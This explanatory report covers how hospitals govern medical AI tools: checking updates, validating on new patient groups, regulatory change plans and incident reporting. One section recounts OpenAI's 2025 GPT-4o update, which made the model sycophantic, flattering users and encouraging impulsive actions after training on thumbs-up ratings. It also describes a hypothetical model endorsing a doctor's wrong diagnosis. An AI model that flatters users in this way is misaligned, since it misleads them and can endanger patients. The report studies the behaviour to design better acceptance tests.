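Most AI tools on the market are locked, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for governing updates to medical AI. They do not keep learning from a hospital's patients, so they change only when the manufacturer releases a new version. This makes updates easier to plan for, but their effects can still be large.

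The College's second case concerns a tool that counts and measures lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be early cancers. After an update, staff noticed differences in the results and audited scans that both versions had analysed. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change decisions about follow-up.

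The College does not report how many scans the audit covered or which version was right, so the new version may have been the better one. Even an improvement can mislead doctors, because they judge nodules partly by whether they grow. If the new version measures every nodule as 8% wider, the calculated volume is 26% larger (1.08³ = 1.26). An unchanged nodule would then seem to have grown if the old version measured the patient's first scan and the new version measured the second. The hospital can prevent this by running the earlier scan through the new version before comparing the two.

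In a much larger comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial mammography tool on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The tool scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. The new version gave a 10 to 689 of the 737 cancers that screening had found, compared with 642 for the old version. The new version was clearly better overall, but although 58 cancers rose to a 10, 11 dropped below it. For 3 of those 11, both radiologists had reported at least intermediate suspicion.

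Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, show even more clearly how a total can hide changes. Under the new version, 23 of these 200 cancers moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it. The total scoring 10 fell only from 90 to 89, so a hospital comparing totals would conclude that nothing had changed. The new version also gave 5% more examinations a score of 10, which means more work for any hospital that has a second radiologist read them.

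### Comparing two versions on the same cases

To run a check like this on the collapsed-lung tool, the hospital first records the current version and the date of the planned update. It also asks what the manufacturer has changed and how the manufacturer tested the new version. The College suggests asking suppliers how they manage and communicate updates, and whether they support local testing. If the supplier cannot keep the old version available, the hospital should save that version's outputs before the update, because it may not be able to produce them afterwards.

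The next step is to set acceptance limits before anyone sees the results. The hospital might decide that sensitivity must not fall by more than three percentage points, that flags must not exceed ten a day, and that an expert must review every collapsed lung that only the old version detected.

Then it runs both versions on the same past X-rays. Suppose last year's 500 collapsed lungs come out like this:

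| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 435 | 15 | 450 |
| Old version misses | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

Sensitivity has risen from 90% to 91%. Allowing for chance, the true change is probably between a fall of 1.3 points and a rise of 3.3, so the update meets the three-point limit. The 15 newly missed cases are still worth reviewing. If six of them are among the 60 patients over 80, and none of the 20 newly detected cases are, sensitivity in that group has fallen from 75% to 65% even though overall sensitivity has risen. The hospital might then keep the old version, or accept the new one and have radiologists read older patients' X-rays sooner.

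Using the same cases for both versions also reduces the number needed. If *a* is the share of cases that only the old version catches and *b* the share that only the new one catches, the approximate number of confirmed cases is:

n = [1.645 × √(a + b) + 0.842 × √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

As in the previous section, 1.645 and 0.842 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Suppose the miss rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, with *a* at 12% and *b* at 2%. The hospital needs about 85 cases, compared with 157 in each of two separate samples. These cases are already in its archive, so it doesn't have to wait for new patients.

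The archive is slightly biased against the new version, because a collapsed lung that both the old version and the original report missed will count as a false alarm if the new version flags it. The expert therefore has to review X-rays that only the new version flagged, as well as those that only the old one did.

Past cases cannot show whether the update works with the hospital's current equipment and connections. The new version should therefore run in shadow mode first, while the old one continues to set the order of the reading list. Two weeks would include nearly 2,000 X-rays and more than 100 flags, enough to reveal a broken connection or a large jump in false alarms. It would include only about 19 collapsed lungs, which is too few to measure sensitivity.

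*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's mammography tool did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When the tool then ran at 12 sites without affecting care, the incoming data differed enough that its threshold needed recalibrating. The study reports no update to the tool between the two tests, so a hospital should expect some surprises even from a version that passed a large test on old images.

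A hospital can also release an update gradually. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) sets out a sequence in which the hospital tests the update locally, gives it to a small group of users, monitors them closely and then extends it to everyone, with conditions for returning to the old version agreed in advance. For the collapsed-lung tool, the first users could be the radiologists at one site. Close monitoring might mean checking every flag for a month instead of waiting for the next audit.

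A change to the colour of a button would not need all these checks, but some small changes are riskier than they look. Participants at the MHRA's February 2026 workshop gave the example of a shifted decimal point. Updates can also add functions that the archive cannot test. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) describes updates that slightly improved accuracy and enabled the tool to report new findings, such as skin thickening. A hospital whose archive records only cancers would have no reference answers for these findings.

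### When outputs vary between runs

The collapsed-lung tool should give the same answer each time it analyses the same X-ray. A summariser built on a language model may write a different summary each time it reads the same record, so if the old and new versions produce different summaries, the update may not be the cause.

The hospital can first measure how much the old version's summaries vary between runs. Suppose it runs the old version twice on 200 records, and a reviewer finds a clinically important difference between the two summaries for 12 of them (6%). If the old and new versions differ on 14 records, the update has probably made little difference. If they differ on 50, the update has changed something, and the reviewer needs to find out whether the new summaries are better or worse. She should compare them without knowing which version produced each summary.

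Differences between outputs are a crude measure on their own, because two summaries can use different words and both be right. The MHRA's workshop participants suggested measuring invented content, missing information and misplaced emphasis. They also saw value in having a second AI system grade the outputs, though it might miss the same things as the first.

Staff must also choose between testing more records and testing each record more often. If they have time to check 400 summaries, testing 400 records once each gives a better estimate of the average error rate than testing 40 records ten times each. But a single run can easily miss an occasional error. If the new version leaves out a penicillin allergy in 5% of its summaries of a certain record, one run has a 5% chance of revealing the error and 20 runs have a 64% chance. A sensible compromise is to test most records once and repeat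 the test for a few in which an error would be dangerous.

### A general-purpose model that passed its checks

A clinical tool built on a general-purpose model changes when that model is updated, unless the tool's manufacturer can keep using a fixed version. The model's supplier will have tested the new version, but perhaps not for the faults that matter in a hospital. The best-documented example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a consumer product, and the account below comes from its supplier, but the same kind of failure could occur in a model used in a clinical tool.

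OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. One of the changes rewarded the model in training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

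Before OpenAI released the update, tests on standard sets of questions generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to check their impressions against. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The company had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle.

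The failure took only two days to become clear, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A hospital with 200 doctors using a similar model would get far less feedback and might take much longer to notice. Doctors might even rate the new version more highly. If a doctor tells a sycophantic model that she suspects a migraine, it may agree and play down the signs of a bleed in the brain, and she will probably find the answer helpful. User ratings are therefore a poor acceptance test. The hospital should include test cases in which the user suggests a wrong diagnosis, and count how often each version corrects it.

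Participants at the MHRA's workshop worried that underlying models may change without this being clear. A hospital can ask the manufacturer to name the exact model version the tool uses, to keep using that version where possible, and to give notice before switching. If the supplier withdraws old versions, keeping one only postpones testing its replacement, but it lets the hospital choose when to test.

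### Predetermined change control plans

If manufacturers had to wait for a regulator to review every improvement, they might leave a deteriorating tool unchanged. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers in Europe to sell tools whose models never change. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid this. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the tool, and the regulator reviews them along with the tool. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new review.

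The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts. For the collapsed-lung tool, they might contain the following:

- **Description of modifications:** the manufacturer may retrain the tool on images from new models of X-ray machine.
- **Modification protocol:** it must use test images from several hospitals that played no part in training, and may release the new version only if sensitivity is at least 90% and specificity at least 95%.
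- **Impact assessment:** retraining may improve results on the new machines but worsen them on old ones, so the manufacturer must test both.

If the retrained tool reaches only 88% sensitivity, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer also could not use this plan to extend the tool to children, because that would change the tool's intended purpose. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026) adds that an FDA-authorised plan does not give a tool blanket permission to learn by itself or let the manufacturer replace the model without restriction.

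Manufacturers already use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Under its plan, the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets that the FDA had accepted for the original. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

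A plan does not replace the hospital's own check, because an update that passed the manufacturer's tests may still not suit local machines and patients. But a plan can make the check easier to organise. The FDA recommends that a tool's labelling disclose the plan, describe the changes made under it and explain how users will hear about them. A hospital could read the labelling before buying the tool to see what kinds of update to expect.

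The plans have a firm legal basis only in some places. In the United States, Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, and the FDA's current guidance is a reissue from August 2025. In Britain, the MHRA supports them, but at the time of its workshop they were not yet part of device law and the MHRA's guidance was still general. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding them to EU device law, and the proposal was still under negotiation as of August 2026, according to Freyer and colleagues. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider defined in advance do not need a new assessment, but the Act's high-risk rules will not apply until August 2028. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider has to give.

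Plans suit improvements that a manufacturer can foresee. Freyer and colleagues doubt that plans will help the most innovative tools much, because the makers of these tools often cannot predict what they will want to change. They also note that in the United States a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. This limit seems reasonable for a tool that affects diagnoses, because nobody can judge in advance whether the tests for a change are good enough if the change cannot yet be described.

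### Significant changes and small changes that add up

Regulators generally want to reassess a tool after a significant change, but have not settled what counts as significant. At its workshop, the MHRA tried out a draft flowchart that covered, in order, the product's intended purpose, the change to the product and the impact of that change. Participants from industry, the NHS, regulators and universities applied their ideas to three real products, including the record summariser mentioned earlier. They agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably be significant, and most thought the same of a shift from professional to lay users. They thought minor changes to a language model's instructions could often fall within a plan, but a switch to another version of the underlying model usually could not.

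They also concluded that the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its importance. The Scottish mammography case supports this conclusion, because an upgrade that did not impair human readers' performance tripled the tool's recall rate. Some participants wanted regulators involved in most changes, while others preferred lighter oversight. The published findings are not MHRA policy.

China has a more definite rule. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), its regulator normally treats any change to the algorithm as major. New training data count as a major change only if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. That result depends heavily on the size of the test. In separate samples of 50 collapsed lungs, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would not be statistically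 significant, but in samples of 5,000, even a fall from 90% to 88.5% would be. A rule based on the largest acceptable fall in performance would make more clinical sense.

The Chinese rule has the great advantage of comparing each update with the last registered version, not with the previous update. Suppose the hypothetical hospital compares each new version of the collapsed-lung tool only with the one before and accepts a fall in sensitivity of up to three percentage points. Four updates that each lost 2.5 points would all pass, but together they would reduce sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The hospital should therefore also compare each new version with the original.

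Participants at the MHRA's workshop strongly agreed that somebody has to track such cumulative change. They wanted a plan that defines how the manufacturer will measure it and when the total effect requires reassessment. Some of this change may not affect accuracy. A series of small changes to wording and layout could lead clinicians to rely on a summariser more and check it less, even if its summaries stayed equally good. Testing the tool on old cases would not reveal that, so the hospital would also have to monitor how clinicians review the outputs.

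The archive of test cases goes out of date as machines and patients change. Workshop participants discussed this problem for Eye2Gene, a tool that looks for inherited eye diseases and may cover more genes over time. They thought the test cases would probably have to change with the tool, but that this would also change the baseline for comparison. A hospital can deal with this by running the current version on both the old and new test cases when it replaces them. If the collapsed-lung tool scores 90% on the old set and 87% on the new one, the hospital knows that the new cases are harder for the tool and won't attribute the three-point drop to the next update.

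## Checking a tool on new groups of patients

An AI tool that nobody has changed can still start to fail when a hospital uses it on different patients. The hospital may switch the tool on at a second site, open a children's unit or take referrals from another town. The new patients may look different on a scan because of their age, build or skin colour. The disease may be rarer among them, so a smaller share of the tool's positive results will be correct. The same sign may also mean something different. For example, a heart that is large relative to the chest may be abnormal in an adult but normal in a toddler.

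### When the disease is rarer

Suppose the hypothetical hospital installs its collapsed-lung tool at a sister site that also takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, mostly for family doctors whose patients have a cough. Only 0.2% of these X-rays show a collapsed lung, compared with 1% at the main hospital. If sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 95%, the positive predictive value is:

(0.9 × 0.002) / (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.998) ≈ 3.5%

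Among the new patients, the tool correctly flags 90 of 100 collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 2,495 other X-rays. About 3.5% of its flags are therefore correct, compared with about 15% at the main hospital. Total flags fall only from 2,925 to 2,585, so the radiologists do nearly as much extra work to find about a fifth as many collapsed lungs. If 25 radiologists share the reading, each sees about two flags a week and a correct one three or four times a year. Getting back to 15% would require a specificity of 99%, and raising the tool's threshold enough to achieve this would probably make it miss more cases.

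Sensitivity may not stay at 90% either, because family doctors' patients probably have smaller collapses than people who arrive by ambulance. If it fell to 70%, the site would have 30 misses a year instead of 10, but the positive predictive value would fall only from 3.5% to 2.7%. A hospital that audited only the flagged X-rays could easily overlook the drop in sensitivity.

The positive predictive values of commercial tools depend on prevalence in the same way. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a chest X-ray tool on 940 adults at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. For collapsed lungs, the tool had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 98% and a positive predictive value of 48%. But every patient in the study had also needed a CT scan, and 2.2% of the X-rays showed a collapsed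 lung. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 7%.

### One sepsis model in four health systems

Prevalence alone does not predict how a tool will do in a new place. The 2026 study of the updated Epic sepsis model by Wong and colleagues covered four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. These were the results at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system:

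| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan. If the model had had the same specificity at MetroHealth as at Michigan, only about 6% of its positive results at MetroHealth would have been correct. In fact, 20% were, because far fewer patients without sepsis crossed the threshold.

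Wong and colleagues suggest that the model works better for sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than for sepsis that develops during their stay. If so, a hospital that tested the model in its emergency department and then introduced it on the wards would be using it on patients for whom it works less well. The study did not measure the two settings separately, and the hospitals also differed in how complex their patients were, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

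### Adult tools and children's bodies

Children look different from adults on a scan, and the same sign can mean something different in a child. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult models to children without adapting them. All but two reported worse performance. For lung nodules, sensitivity ranged from 68% to 100% in adults and from 26% to 68% in children. Results were worst in children aged two and under.

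The size of the loss is uncertain because many of the studies were small or used unusual groups of patients, and some shared the same patients. Children of different ages also need separate evidence. Two of the CT studies included only patients aged 12 to 18, so good results in them would be little evidence of how well a tool works in toddlers.

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to recognise an enlarged heart on adult X-rays, then ran them on X-rays of healthy children. Among children under 11, the models gave more false positives the younger the child was. A likely reason is that a young child's heart normally takes up more of the width of the chest, which in an adult can be a sign of an enlarged heart. Adjusting the images for differences in contrast and quality did not solve the problem.

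### A child's head scan

The Royal College of Radiologists illustrates the danger with a case from a busy general hospital. An AI tool moved abnormal CT head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list, but its manufacturer had not designed it for children. The tool did not prioritise the scan of a child with a bleed in the brain. The radiographer noticed the abnormality but told nobody, assuming that the tool would flag it. The radiologist found the bleed several hours later. The College's guidance calls the case both a "hypothetical illustration" and "an anonymised clinical example", so it is unclear whether it happened.

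Similar misunderstandings have happened, though the evidence is anecdotal. *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (Sammer, 2022) mentions at least a couple of cases where people took a missing flag to mean that the tool had found nothing abnormal, when nobody had run the tool on the children's scans. A reading list could prevent this by marking each scan as "flagged", "not flagged" or "not analysed", so that staff do not have to remember which patients the tool covers.

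Even with clear labels and everyone understanding how a triage tool works, children whose scans it doesn't process may wait longer, because the tool speeds up some patients by moving them ahead of others. Sammer suggests checking whether children's reports are taking longer. Counting the eligible scans that the tool failed to process won't reveal this delay, because the children's scans were never eligible.

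The department in the Royal College's case kept the tool for adults and automatically moved every child's head scan to the top of the list. This is a good solution where few patients are children, since it needs no AI and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The College also recommends a second safeguard, such as having radiographers tell the radiologist directly about critical findings.

### What manufacturers disclose about children

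The American College of Radiology (ACR) publicly warned about this risk in 2022, when every imaging triage tool cleared by the FDA was for adults only. Its Pediatric AI Workgroup's *Triage algorithms for medical imaging pose a safety risk to children* (2022) called such tools an "immediate threat to pediatric patient care". According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the ACR also described a tool that had missed a bleed in a child's brain.

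Information on whether devices suit children has remained poor since then. The Royal College cites a 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues, *Safe for kids?*, in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of radiology AI devices. Even a label that includes children is weak evidence that a device suits them. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI devices labelled for children in 2024. Only 28 had test data that included children, 22 had been tested on adults alone, and no information was available for the other 99.

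A hospital also cannot expect manufacturers to extend their adult tools to children soon. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* found that only seven companies (1.9%) had later widened a device's approved use to include children.

Requiring manufacturers to state whether a tool is for children would help. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the Label* (2026) supports this but warns of a risk, because small markets and ethical limits on trials already hold back devices for children. A company could comply by writing "adults only" and never testing the tool on a child. That label would still help a hospital decide which scans to send to the tool, but it would not help children.

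Evidence is similarly lacking for other groups. Only 31 (4.5%) of 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023 came with a report of the test patients' demographics, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

### Local validation and its cost

Local validation means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. The first step is to ask the manufacturer in writing which patients and uses it has validated the tool for. If the answer excludes the new group, good local results do not bring that group within the tool's intended purpose. If a tool has not been explicitly validated in children, the Royal College advises hospitals either to avoid using it on children or to apply rigorous oversight and audit.

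The collapsed-lung tool's intended purpose covers the adults at the sister site, so the question is how well it works on them. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that the supplier, a local clinical lead, a specialist in the measurement and a statistician start by defining the patients, the setting, the decision and what staff may do with each result.

A random sample would be inefficient, since 1,000 X-rays from the sister site would include about two collapsed lungs. The team could instead take all 100 collapsed lungs from last year's reports and add 400 randomly chosen X-rays without one. That would measure sensitivity to within about six percentage points and specificity to within about two. Collapsed lungs would be 100 times as common in this sample as they really are, so the team would have to calculate the positive predictive value from the formula above,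 using the measured sensitivity and specificity and the site's true prevalence. With 90 correct flags and 20 false ones, the positive predictive value would be 82% in the sample but 3.5% in the radiologists' everyday work.

Validation mainly takes up experts' time. If two radiologists each spend two minutes on each of the 500 X-rays, they need about 33 hours in total, enough time to report 1,000 patients' X-rays. They also have to settle their disagreements, and someone has to extract the images and run the tool. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* also identifies reliable reference answers as a practical bottleneck. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) explains that American hospitals often have to pay for AI from their IT budgets, with no new income to cover it. Validation adds to this expense, which the hospital already struggles to justify.

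Quick tests can be too small to measure a tool's sensitivity precisely. For language models that extract information from mental health notes, *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* proposes a minimum of 100 local notes, which two clinicians label independently. It gives the example of requiring a sensitivity of at least 85% for safety-critical findings such as self-harm. But if only ten of the 100 notes mention self-harm and the model finds nine, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The team should keep adding notes until enough of them mention self-harm.

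Small hospitals may not have enough patients to adjust a model locally. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* describes a hospital network in which two smaller sites had too little data to meet guidelines for doing so. When they used a model from the main site, it still ranked patients almost as well, but its predicted risks became moderately less accurate. These sites most need the larger hospital's help, because its results do not fully apply to them.

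### Small groups and reassuring averages

After a tool goes live, a hospital can break its results down by patient group, but evidence about small groups accumulates slowly. Suppose one group makes up a tenth of the main hospital's patients and has 50 of its 500 collapsed lungs each year. The tool's miss rate rises from 10% to 20% for this group and stays at 10% for everyone else. The hospital's yearly misses rise from 50 to 55, well within the normal range of 37 to 63, and overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 89%.

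To detect the change within the group, the hospital needs the 69 confirmed cases calculated earlier, which would take about 17 months to collect. For a group that makes up 2% of patients, it would take nearly seven years.

A cumulative sum can shorten the wait. With the earlier threshold of 3, it takes about 50 cases on average to detect a doubled miss rate, or a year for the group that makes up a tenth of patients. False alarms are also ten times less frequent in this group, at about one a decade, so the hospital can use a more sensitive threshold. Lowering it to 2 would reduce the average detection time to about eight months, with a false alarm roughly once every four years.

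Testing on archived cases is quicker still. If the hospital has five years of X-rays, it can run the tool on about 250 of the group's past cases before going live. Local validation is therefore the best chance to find existing problems, though monitoring is still needed to catch those that develop later. The hospital cannot use its archive to test the tool on patient groups it has never treated.

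Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. After accounting for differences in sepsis rates, they found no clear sign that it worked worse for any group. This is more reassuring for large groups than for small ones. Only 30 of the 1,850 encounters with sepsis at MetroHealth involved Asian patients, so even a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. A hospital should therefore show the number of cases beside every group's result and avoid calling the tool safe for a group with only a handful of cases.

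Whoever checks the tool should choose the patient groups in advance, based on what might plausibly affect the tool's performance. For chest X-rays, these could include age, body size and whether the patient was lying down. Testing every possible group would produce false alarms, but leaving out a group because it is small would mean the check misses any problem there.

### Pooling results across hospitals

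If ten similar hospitals combined their results for the small group, they would reach 69 cases in about seven weeks instead of 17 months. They would not have to exchange patients' records, because each hospital could run its own analysis and share only the results, as Wong and colleagues' sites did. In Britain, hospitals can find others with the same tool through a registry run by the Royal College of Radiologists.

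Sometimes one organisation already has data from many hospitals. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) examined a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, using scans that 44 British hospitals had sent to the same remote reporting company. Employees of an AI supplier co-wrote the audit, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The audit covered only patients aged 18 and over, and pooling data from many hospitals doesn't show how well a tool works for a group that all of them leave out.

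Pooled figures can mislead when one hospital supplies most of the cases. In Basar and colleagues' study, 17 of the 21 collapsed lungs came from a single hospital, so the overall sensitivity of 90% mostly reflects the tool's performance there. Another hospital had no collapsed lungs among its 299 X-rays, so the study could not measure the tool's sensitivity at that site. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, therefore recommends reporting results for each site as well as the average.

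Results for each site also help to explain differences between groups. If most of the older patients in a pooled dataset attend a hospital with outdated X-ray machines, the tool may seem to work badly for older people when the machines are the problem. Comparing older and younger patients within each hospital would help to separate the effect of age from the effect of the machines.

### Skin tone and missing data

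Even a whole country may have too little data on some groups of patients. The MHRA's February 2026 workshop discussed Dermosight, a DeepX AI tool that helps clinicians assess possible skin cancers in a pharmacy-based service. British datasets contain few images of darker skin, and making the tool reliable across all groups might take around ten times as much data as Britain has.

The manufacturer could limit the tool to people with lighter skin, but that would exclude others from the service. It could use images from abroad or synthetic images, though regulators have not settled whether to accept these, and participants warned that synthetic images might amplify bias. DeepX favoured a predetermined change control plan that would let it retrain the tool as better data arrived. That seems a sensible way to improve the tool, but it does not protect the patients who use it in the meantime. The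 service could send people with darker skin straight to a dermatologist until there is evidence that the tool works for them, provided they do not wait longer as a result.

Monitoring the gap would also be difficult. Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so confirmed cases would accumulate slowly. The service would have to record skin tone, because ethnicity is only a rough substitute for it.

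### Gradual use beyond the intended purpose

A hospital may start using a tool on new groups of patients without anyone deciding to. A new clinic connects its X-ray machine to the network, or an emergency department starts seeing more teenagers, and the new patients' images go to the tool automatically. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* warns that hospitals treating both adults and children could accidentally run adult head-bleed tools on children, and that the results could falsely alarm or reassure staff.

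Participants at the MHRA's workshop thought that manufacturers should plan for foreseeable misuse, and that monitoring should be able to detect it. They also worried about broadly worded purposes. If a manufacturer says that a tool is for "all patients", a hospital cannot easily tell when it is using the tool on groups of patients the manufacturer did not test, and regulators cannot easily judge whether a change is significant.

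Changes in the patient mix can be fairly easy to track. Image files usually record the patient's age, so software can stop children's X-rays from reaching an adult tool. A monthly count of patients by age, site and referring department would show other changes and needs no reference answers. If X-rays of family doctors' patients rose from 5% to 30% of the collapsed-lung tool's total, the hospital would know to recalculate the positive predictive value before radiologists complained about false alarms.

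Changes in how staff use the outputs are harder to see. Emergency doctors might gradually start treating an unflagged X-ray as normal, although the manufacturer intended the tool only to reorder the reading list. The hospital could look for this by counting how many patients with unflagged X-rays go home before the radiologist's report. A rise might also mean that the department is busier, so the hospital could compare these patients with those who had wrist or ankle X-rays, which the tool does not analyse. If early departures have not risen in that second group, the hospital should ask the doctors what they think a missing flag means.

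## Collecting incidents and near misses

A hospital's tests and charts detect only the failures that somebody thought to measure. Incident reports can reveal others because clinicians can describe anything odd they notice. So far, these reports have revealed little about AI tools. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for reports on 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. For 826 (91%), they found neither an incident report in the FDA's database nor a manufacturer's safety notice in 18 European countries. They matched reports by the names of devices and manufacturers, so they may have missed some. But those 826 include 22 of the 43 devices that were later recalled, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that a tool is safe.

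### From the clinician to a correction

Suppose a man comes to the hypothetical hospital's emergency department with chest pain, and a radiographer X-rays him at 11:00 with a portable machine. The collapsed-lung tool doesn't flag the X-ray, so it waits in the ordinary queue. At 15:00 a radiologist opens it and finds a large collapsed lung. She rings the emergency department, and a doctor drains the air. The man recovers fully, but the delay could have killed him, so this is a near miss.

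The radiologist then files a report in the hospital's incident system. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, advises hospitals to adapt these systems to capture AI-related problems, whether clinical or technical. Without an AI category, this event might be recorded as a late radiology report, and the people who look after the tool might never hear of it.

The hospital's safety team checks the tool's log and discovers that the tool never analysed the image. An engineer had upgraded the portable machines a week earlier, and their image files no longer included the patient's age. The tool rejects any X-ray without an age because its manufacturer intends it only for adults. On the radiologist's screen, a rejected X-ray looked the same as one the tool had cleared. The team finds 60 other rejected X-rays, asks radiologists to read those still waiting, and tells the manufacturer.

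The manufacturer investigates, decides whether the law requires a report to the regulator, and checks whether other hospitals have the same portable machines. The regulator can compare the report with others about the same product. If the problem is widespread, the manufacturer warns all its customers, which in Europe means issuing a field safety notice. The notice might tell hospitals to check their files for missing ages until a new version of the tool labels rejected X-rays "not analysed". A more serious fault might lead to a recall. Somebody should also tell the radiologist what happened as a result of her report, since she has little reason to file another if she hears nothing.

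Incidents and near misses can go unreported at every step. If clinicians reported half of them, the hospital passed on half of those reports, and the manufacturer passed on half of what it received, only one event in eight would reach the regulator.

### Who must report, and how fast

In the United States, the hospital would have no legal duty to report this near miss. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days, but they do not have to report malfunctions that injured nobody. The manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). It has 30 days to do so from when it learns of the event, but here it would learn of the event only if the hospital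 chose to tell it.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, gives manufacturers the main duty to report serious incidents. These include events that might have led to death or a serious decline in someone's health, so this near miss would probably count. A manufacturer can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. The regulation asks member states to encourage clinicians and patients to report, and some countries also require hospitals to do so. Manufacturers report to national authorities, and the reporting module of the shared European database was not yet in use when *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* appeared. A reform proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 could change these rules.

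British rules that took effect in June 2025 give manufacturers similar duties and the same time limits. Clinicians and patients can report problems to the MHRA through its voluntary Yellow Card scheme.

| Rules | Who must report | What they must report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public |
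| US device reporting | Hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| EU vigilance | Manufacturers | Serious incidents, including some near misses | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| British device rules | Manufacturers | Serious incidents, defined much as in the EU | As in the EU |
| Yellow Card | Nobody (voluntary for clinicians and patients) | Any suspected problem with a device | None |

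The EU's AI Act will add a duty for hospitals once its high-risk rules apply in August 2028. Under Article 26, a hospital that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk AI system must tell the provider (usually the device's manufacturer) immediately and must also inform the authorities. Providers of AI devices already report safety incidents under device law, so the Act as adopted in 2024 limits their additional reports to breaches of fundamental rights, which might include a tool unlawfully discriminating against an ethnic group.

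The device rules do not cover software that is not a medical device, including many AI scribes. Scribes were the AI tools most often encountered by respondents to a 2026 survey by ECRI, an American patient safety charity. If a scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a letter, the hospital may have no obvious place to report the omission except its own incident system and the supplier's helpdesk.

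### What a useful report contains

The safety team could solve the case of the missing ages only because the tool's log had recorded the rejection. A report that said "AI missed a collapsed lung" would have sent the manufacturer looking for a fault in the image analysis. These are the details the investigators need:

| What to record | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The tool's version and threshold, and the X-ray machine's software version | Whether an update caused the problem |
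| Input | The original image file, including its header | Whether the tool received what it needed |
| Output | "Rejected: no age", with the time | Whether the tool made an error or did not run |
| What the user saw | No flag and no sign of the rejection | Whether the display misled her |
| What the user did | Opened the X-ray at 15:00 and rang the department | How staff caught the problem, and how late |
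| Outcome | Large collapsed lung, drained; full recovery | How serious the event was, and what the right answer was |

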